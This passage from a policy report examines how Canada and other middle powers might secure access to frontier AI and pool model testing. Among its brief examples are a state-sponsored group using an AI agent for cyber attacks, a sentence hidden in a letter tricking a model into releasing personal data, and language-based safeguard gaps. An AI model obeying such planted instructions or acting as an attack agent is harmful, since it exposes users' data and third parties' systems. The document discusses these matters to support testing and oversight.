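| Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Ability to judge and operate models | Some tests need a developer's consent |
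| LawZero | C$150 million | Possibly a safer kind of AI | The research may fail |
| Stake in Cohere | Up to C$1.6 billion | A domestic supplier and a share in its profits | Its models are below the frontier |

Woodward and Rogoyski want access guarantees to include published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exceptions for allies and remedies if access fails. Washington may refuse to promise so much. Leicht suggests dealing with the developers instead. A country would offer what they lack most, power and quick permits for a data centre, and the developer would promise to sell it the same models that American customers get. If the US government then tried to cut that country off, the developer would have strong reason to object because it would have a large investment to protect.

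Canada has plenty of energy, so it could probably make an attractive offer. In the interview, Leicht put the benchmark at about a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years. A data centre of that size costs nearly $40 billion, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, but Leicht expects the companies to pay for most of it. But the promise would cover only models on general sale. Leicht thinks a country would also have to meet strict American security standards to get restricted models such as Mythos. A data centre deal would therefore help Canadian businesses without giving the institute anything to test before release.

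The fallback is insurance against another shutdown like the one in June 2026. Fortune (2026) concluded afterwards that customers of American frontier models needed other options for anything essential. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. In practice that means one American and one Chinese supplier. The Canadian government is unlikely to accept that pairing for sensitive work, so the open-weight model would be its main protection.

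That model has to be ready before anyone needs it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing the weights domestically, because a government could block downloads as easily as it blocks access to a closed model. In July, the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A country that stores its own copy also needs machines to run the model for many users at once. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for Kimi K3, four times the number needed to hold one copy of the model in memory. The chips would almost certainly be American, so the country would still depend on the United States for replacements.

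Basic cyber security has the most immediate benefits. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used one of the company's AI agents to attack about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but only a few of the attacks succeeded. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run campaigns seen so far have exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. A hospital that fixes those weaknesses is better protected whichever model the attackers use.

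They wrote this in August, before two models solved the UK institute's Zero Energy range. That result suggests that networks need more protection against attackers who have already got in. It doesn't show that good basic security no longer keeps attackers out, because the models started inside the network.

Woodward and Rogoyski also say that a pound spent on securing critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more protection than one spent on training a model. This isn't an argument against independent testing, which they also recommend and estimate would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Canada's institute has averaged about $7 million a year. Even if the money announced in June 2026 doubled that, its budget would be near the bottom of their range.

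### LawZero and Cohere

The government plans to put more money into LawZero, and much more into Cohere, than into its AI safety institute. It would own shares in Cohere that it could sell later, perhaps at a profit, but until then it would have less money for other things.

Testers can report that a model is dangerous, but someone also has to work out how to build a safer one, and LawZero might. Solomon called Canada's role in this work "very leading". Leicht thinks such projects are unlikely to succeed, and that if someone does discover a better way to build AI, it will probably be a frontier developer with far more computing power. He may be right about the odds, but C$150 million is a small amount to spend on something that could help every country.

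Cohere is easier to defend as a supplier than as a source of influence. A department that runs Cohere's models on Canadian machines could keep working through another American shutdown. Leicht doubts that a company behind the frontier solves the larger problem. If the United States keeps its best models to itself, an inferior model won't make up for the loss, and if it sells them, Canada can buy those instead. He grants that such a company can weaken American leverage a little and give its home country secure access to AI for work that doesn't need the best model. That probably includes much government work, such as summarising documents or answering routine letters.

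Neither investment shows the government what the newest American model can do. LawZero's researchers could help design tests, and Cohere's engineers know how companies train and deploy models. But the institute would still need its own staff, partly because it shouldn't have to rely on Cohere to assess Cohere's competitors.

### Keeping a choice

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues for a position between dependence and trying to match the superpowers. It says middle powers need enough capacity, choice and bargaining power to keep their dependence from becoming subordination. They should be able to switch suppliers when they have to, while still buying American technology and using Chinese open-weight models where that is safe.

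The report, published in September, recommends concentrating on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and railways. Buyers there may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Governments could create a market by promising to buy such systems from each other's companies. EU public authorities alone spend about €2 trillion a year, so redirecting a small share could matter more than a new research fund.

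Brookings estimates that the plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, which is close to Leicht's figure for a frontier model. Leicht would also object that a country with many second-best systems has no real choice if having the best one determines who wins a war or a market. Whether second-best systems are enough depends on the task. A railway may never need the most capable model, but a cyber agency might if its attackers have it.

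Brookings mentions testing only once, in a list of things countries could do together, but the rest of its plan would create a lot of work for testers. A government that pays extra for a secure and reliable hospital system needs someone to check that it is secure and reliable.

*The Future's Not Set*, an essay by guywj, proposes a cheaper way for middle powers to gain bargaining power. They would pool the assets that AI companies depend on, including Dutch chipmaking machines, South Korean memory and Canadian energy, and bargain for access before anyone spends $500 billion. If the coalition fell apart, its members would have learned that the larger project was hopeless before paying for it. guywj admits that the Dutch got very little from the United States even though they control the only machines that can make the most advanced chips. A group might do better, but Washington could try to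 buy off its members one at a time.

### Does safe deployment require testing skill?

Leicht treats deployment and resilience as an alternative to influencing developers. Other writers think that deployment depends on safety expertise. WiredGov's February 2026 press release, *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, agrees with him that countries like Britain and Canada should compete on using AI. But it argues that people will trust and accept AI only if those who deploy it put safety first. Oladimeji, in an online reply to Leicht, argues that a policymaker in Nigeria who understands misuse can protect citizens at home and contribute more to international talks.

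Woodward and Rogoyski go further, concluding that dependent countries most need the ability to evaluate, contain and operate the available models. The European Commission seems to see a similar connection, since its July plan covers both stronger evaluation and secure access to advanced models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

Suppose a Canadian benefits office uses Fable 5 to sort letters, and another export order forces it to switch to an open-weight model overnight. Before the switch, somebody should have checked whether the replacement handles Canadian French and whether a sentence hidden in a letter can make it release personal data. A British report on simulated network attacks doesn't cover either question. The office, or a central team that helps many offices, would have to run its own tests.

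Those tests are much simpler than full pre-release testing. The team would work with models that Canada already has, so it wouldn't need a developer's permission, and most of the work wouldn't require a cyber range. It would still learn to design fair tests, contain an agent and find out why the agent failed, skills an institute also needs for frontier work. The strongest case for some Canadian testing capacity therefore fits Leicht's own priorities.

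Leicht himself would probably want some of the same people. His plan for an allied frontier model gives each participating government a team like the British task force that became the UK institute. Those teams would explain the project's technical work to ministers and the ministers' concerns to the engineers. He doesn't ask the teams to run tests, but people with testing experience would be better at the job.

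His argument is harder to answer for unreleased models, because Canadian defenders could get much of their early warning from the UK institute as long as it keeps its access.

### Do developers listen to small states?

The record so far mostly supports Leicht. Singapore has more experience leading joint tests than most middle powers, yet in May 2026 a minister told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos. He warned members not to assume "early access to every frontier model", ORF Middle East reports. The EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of talks before it could start testing Mythos 5, even though the EU is a far larger market than Canada.

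OpenAI listened to Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but that was in a crisis and involved no test results. It is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would treat an ordinary report from the institute.

Forethought agrees with Leicht that middle powers must protect their leverage and that access to frontier AI is the most important way to do it. It recommends that they insist on the same commercial terms American companies get. Testing would add very little leverage of this kind, because a developer that wants electricity or chips will listen to a country that has them, however good its testers are.

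But a useful bug report can influence a developer even when the testers have no leverage over it. If Canadian testers found that a model gives dangerous answers in Inuktitut that it refuses to give in English, its developer would have good reasons to fix the problem, including protecting its reputation and avoiding lawsuits. OpenAI fixed a flaw in ChatGPT Agent in a day because the flaw was real and the testers could show how it worked. The US centre also had an agreement with OpenAI and the backing of OpenAI's home government, so Canada might have to wait longer for a reply.

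Canada could find out fairly cheaply whether testing brings influence, starting with a small test of two models' safeguards in Canadian French. The institute could send the results to the developers privately, give them time to respond, and repeat the test on the next versions. If the developers ignored several well-documented flaws, Leicht's pessimism would look justified even for voluntary testing. If they fixed the flaws, Canada would have its first public evidence that a developer had changed a model because of its tests.

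## Could several countries share one testing body?

A small Canadian team could test only one or two subjects and might have little influence with developers. Several countries could pool their testers instead. Since September 2026, Mark Carney and Evan Solomon have promoted an international "technology stability board" that might do this, but they have described its job differently.

### What Carney and Solomon have proposed

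Before he proposed a new body, Carney drew a parallel between AI and the 2008 financial crisis in response to the export directive of June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. "We have similar things in terms of model risk," he said. He called for redundancy in AI, as regulators had demanded of banks.

In mid-September Carney told Bloomberg that a technology stability board "along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would make sense", as CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an international group that monitors the financial system and recommends how to make it safer. Carney became its chair in November 2011 and later began a second three-year term, according to WatersTechnology's *Carney Reappointed FSB Chairman*.

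Solomon described a more ambitious body. On 22 September he said the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they are supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. He had discussed it with his G7 counterparts that day, and had convened another meeting of ministers on AI safety on 18 September. Narcity calls the ministers at the 18 September meeting G20 ministers, while the Cabinet Office calls them "like-minded", so it's unclear whether China, for example, took part.

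At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Carney said governments should at least develop ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents, according to NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*. Neither task requires access to an unreleased model. He had raised the subject with China's president, Xi Jinping, but EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) notes that the Canadian summary of their meeting named no mechanism or timetable.

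On 3 December Solomon said that Canada wanted to set something up "very quickly". According to Global News, when reporters asked whether the board was going ahead or still theoretical, he said only that Canada was working with its allies. No charter, budget or list of members has become public.

### How others have responded

The US government is hostile to international oversight of AI. In September, Carney and the leaders of about twenty other countries, including Germany, South Africa and Turkey, asked UN members to explore an international institution for AI. It would set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when a model crossed a capability threshold. The same week, President Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

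The EU has been friendlier. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she wanted to "team up on model evaluation, verification, early warning" with Canada, Britain and others, but she did not commit the EU to joining a board.

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the British prime minister wants to use his country's year in charge of the G20 to broker a global agreement on AI. He has asked the UK institute to write international standards with industry and has offered its expertise to other countries, according to Elbalad News' *كارني يرحب بمبادرة رئيس الوزراء البريطاني لتعزيز التعاون الدولي بشأن الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Carney welcomed the initiative. Burnham hopes to conclude a "pact" at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, but few people know what form it would take, and he would need American and Chinese consent,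 according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico. The Canadian board could become part of this pact or compete with it.

Leading developers support some sort of international body, but several want the United States to run it. At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind reportedly asked for a US-led coalition, while OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a forum with shared testing standards. Carney agreed that the United States could lead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition*, but this was before Trump's speech at the UN.

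In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed that the US government establish an AI watchdog. It could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, objects to letting "a few companies in Silicon Valley" set the standards and wants more groups to have a say.

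The nearest thing to an agreement between governments and developers is the Paris Call of 9 November. Six governments, including Canada and France, signed it with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The American and Chinese governments didn't sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Burnham joined a call with President Macron about AI that day, but Britain isn't on Canada's published list of signatories.

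The declaration is voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, does not object to its contents but expects it to fail without regulators to follow up. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* quotes him as saying "it hasn't worked before". His criticism would apply equally to a board that could only make recommendations.

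### How the Financial Stability Board works

The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the G20 economies and a few other financial centres, plus international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. They decide by consensus, and their decisions are not binding. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the board's job as coordinating the work of national authorities and of the bodies that write financial standards.

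The FSB's guidance on AI offered financial institutions a "menu" of 12 practices, such as testing an AI system's performance in proportion to its importance. The FSB asked for comments on a draft in June 2026 and published the final version on 15 October, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). By then it had withdrawn advice from July to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". A treaty could hardly have kept up with the technology this way. But banks can ignore the guidance unless their national supervisor turns it into a rule.

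Peer review puts some pressure on governments. Officials from several members examine how another member has applied the agreed standards, or compare all the members on one subject, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) publishes their report. The FSB can't fine anyone, but a government with a poor report has to explain itself to its peers and to investors.

National supervisors, not the FSB, inspect banks under national laws, and a bank that refuses to show its records can lose its licence. Solomon's board would evaluate models, or at least arrange for others to do so, which would make it closer to a supervisor than to the FSB.

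A more serious weakness of the analogy is that the FSB can leave inspections to its members because they have the power to carry them out, while most AI institutes have to ask developers for permission. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and governs the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers at the end of August about a related gap, warning that many jurisdictions have no protocols for managing the development, release and use of frontier models, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială avansată amenință stabilitatea financiară globală, avertizează șeful Băncii Angliei*.

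The FSB also has the home supervisors of the world's largest banks as members, including those from the United States and China. If the United States stayed out, an AI board would lack the government with the most power over the leading developers. It could still compare methods and share warnings, but it couldn't guarantee that anyone would test a model before release.

Bailey doesn't think regulation has to come before testing. He wants "rigorous model testing, conducted both before and after deployment", and thinks formal rules may follow, according to The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026). He's probably right that testers can learn a lot before anyone passes a law, but until then they would need developers' consent to test models before deployment.

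The International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites, is a stronger model. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that a similar agency for AI could grow out of the Network. The agency would begin with evaluations, move on to monitoring countries' compliance with agreed safeguards, and eventually try inspecting data centres. Countries could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. The FSB has no comparable way to reward cooperation. But the plan needs the support of the countries that control the chips, above all the United States, and Belfield accepts that it might take decades.

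### Three ways to pool testing

Countries could divide the test subjects among their institutes, accept one another's results under common standards, or pay for one joint laboratory. No government has published a plan that explains in enough detail how any of these would work, so the table shows the most likely arrangements.

| | Divided subjects | Accepted results | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
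| Who gets access | The lead institute on each subject, if the developer agrees | Any institute that a developer chooses to supply | The laboratory's cleared staff, if the developer agrees |
| Who pays | Each government, for its own subject | Each government, for the tests it runs | All members, by an agreed formula |
| Who sees secret findings | The lead institute and the allies it trusts | The institute that ran the test; others may get only its conclusion | The staff, and officials whom the members choose |
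| What happens when a member leaves | Its subject may go untested | The others lose its future results | The laboratory loses money and staff, and perhaps its building |

**Dividing the subjects** would save the most money for countries that want to keep their own institutes. Suppose that testing a frontier model properly takes eight teams, one for each subject, and each team has ten people at C$200,000 a year. A country that did everything would spend C$16 million a year on staff. If eight countries took one subject each, each would spend C$2 million. For C$4 million per country, they could put two institutes on every subject, which would provide a second opinion and a replacement if one country left.

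Some of this division already exists. Britain is strongest in testing for cyber attacks, Singapore in testing across languages, and Canada and Australia lead the Network's research on synthetic content. But a cyber range takes months to build, longer than a set of translated prompts, so Britain might reasonably object to paying for the expensive subject while others take the cheap ones.

Getting access to models is the harder problem. A developer that trusts the British with an unreleased model may not trust the country responsible for testing biological risks. The whole group would then have no results on those risks, even if another member had the model and could have run the tests. Members would therefore need a rule for reassigning a subject to an institute that has access.

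**Accepting one another's results** fits better with how developers grant access. If OpenAI gives the UK access to a model and another developer gives access only to the US, all the members can learn about both models, provided each tester is willing to share its results. Developers also avoid repeating the same test for ten governments.

Governments have begun to prepare for this. The signatories of the Paris Call agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). A public repository would hold these findings and possibly test methods. Canada and Britain have separately agreed to work on standards that would let each recognise the other's security practices.

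A common format doesn't make a weak test stronger, and if every member had to accept every other member's results, a developer could take its model to the most lenient institute. Peer review would let the institutes check one another before relying on the results. For example, one institute could hide a dangerous behaviour in an open-weight model and see which of the others found it. An institute that missed it would have to improve before the others accepted its all-clears.

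Secret findings would still be hard to share. A method of getting round a model's safeguards should not go in a public repository, so the partners might learn only that the model had failed. They could delay using the model in a hospital on that basis, but they could not check whether the tester was right.

By sharing a laboratory, countries could pay for equipment and staff that no small member could afford alone. If ten countries equally split the cost of a laboratory with the UK institute's £66 million annual budget, each would pay £6.6 million (about C$12 million) a year, which is more than the Canadian institute's original annual budget of C$10 million. Canada would get a much stronger laboratory for its money, but it would need new funding to keep its own institute as well.

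Companies could fund the testing body instead of taxpayers. Hassabis wants industry to fund his proposed watchdog, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Calls for a U.S.-Led Global AI Watchdog* (2026). But if payments were voluntary, a developer could punish the testing body for an unwelcome result by withholding money. A compulsory levy, fixed several years in advance, would be safer.

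A laboratory representing ten countries might bargain for access better than Canada could alone. At their June summit, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let other countries or companies use advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The laboratory could ask to join. Its legal status would matter more than its location, because under that month's export directive even a laboratory in California would have needed an exemption for its foreign staff.

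The members would also have to agree on who learns what. Every government wants to fix a flaw that lets a model attack a common type of server, but an intelligence agency might prefer to keep it secret and exploit it. Developers would probably not hand over unreleased models unless the laboratory promised to tell them about every flaw it found. Members could receive the conclusions promptly and the technical details only where they needed them for defence.

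A member country's departure would do the most damage to a joint laboratory. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* describes how the OECD's 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax unravelled after Trump withdrew the United States. A long notice period and money paid in advance would give the remaining members time to adjust. They would still have to replace the secret test questions that departing staff knew, and they could lose the secure site if the host country left.

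Accepting one another's results could start soonest of the three options, because it needs no new laboratory and no single agreement with all the developers. The members could limit it to open-weight models at first and extend it as they learned whose tests to trust.

### Could the Network become the shared body?

The Network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, had ten members in late 2025: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It concentrates on how to measure AI systems. Its joint tests and shared guidance have given it more practical experience than any new board would have.

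It has no political authority to require a developer to supply a model or a member to act on a finding, and the technical institutes that do its work can't commit their governments to much. Its membership also differs from the group of countries calling for stronger oversight. Of the six governments on Canada's list of Paris signatories, only Canada and France are members in their own right. Finland and the Netherlands take part only through the EU, and Norway and Bahrain aren't members.

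Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues for giving the Network a larger role. The British think tank says middle powers can either align themselves with the United States or China or coordinate with one another. Alignment may bring investment and some protection, but it doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. The export directive showed this nine days after the article appeared on 3 June.

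Chatham House bases its argument for coordination on two cyber attacks that came weeks apart in 2017. The first disrupted English hospitals and more than 200,000 computers worldwide until a researcher found a way to switch off the malicious code. Chatham House concludes that countries need technical authority, information they can trust, and private channels between governments and with companies. It wants the Network to share information about threats and support cross-border rapid response teams. Britain, Singapore and Switzerland could host private talks during a crisis.

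Governments can begin these tasks without seeing unreleased models, which is an advantage over Solomon's plan. But the tasks suit cyber agencies better than testing institutes. A response team needs people on call and permission to enter the victim's network, which few testers have. The institutes could help by finding out whether a model was able to carry out the attack and whether others could do the same. Chatham House wants cyber and intelligence agencies involved, and those agencies would probably have to lead.

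American membership makes it harder for the Network to take on a political role. Chatham House describes the United States as part of the Network "on paper", although the US centre still does useful technical work with Britain. If the Network started to coordinate pressure on American developers, the United States might leave, and the other members would lose the US centre's expertise.

The FSB's structure offers a possible way round this. It works alongside specialised committees that write the detailed standards for banks, insurers and markets. A technology stability board could likewise make the political decisions, such as when to warn the public or ask a developer for access, while the Network continued to develop test methods. The United States could then stay in the Network without joining the board. The board would still have no power over American developers, but the technical work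 could continue during a political dispute.

### Would countries still need their own testers?

The Financial Stability Board relies on national supervisors who already understand banks. Pooled AI testing would also depend on national expertise, though each country would need less of it. If members divided the subjects among themselves, each would need expertise in at least one. If they accepted one another's results, each would need people who could recognise a bad test, and an institute that wanted others to accept its results would have to show that it could produce good ones, which Canada hasn't yet done in public.

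Of the ways to share testing, a joint laboratory would replace the most national work. For a country that could never hire ten testers, membership might be the only way to take part in pre-release testing. The country would still need a few people at home to explain the findings to hospitals and banks, and to test the systems its own government uses. The countries that supplied the laboratory's staff would probably have the most influence over what it tested. If Canada contributed only money, the laboratory might take a long time to run tests in Inuktitut.
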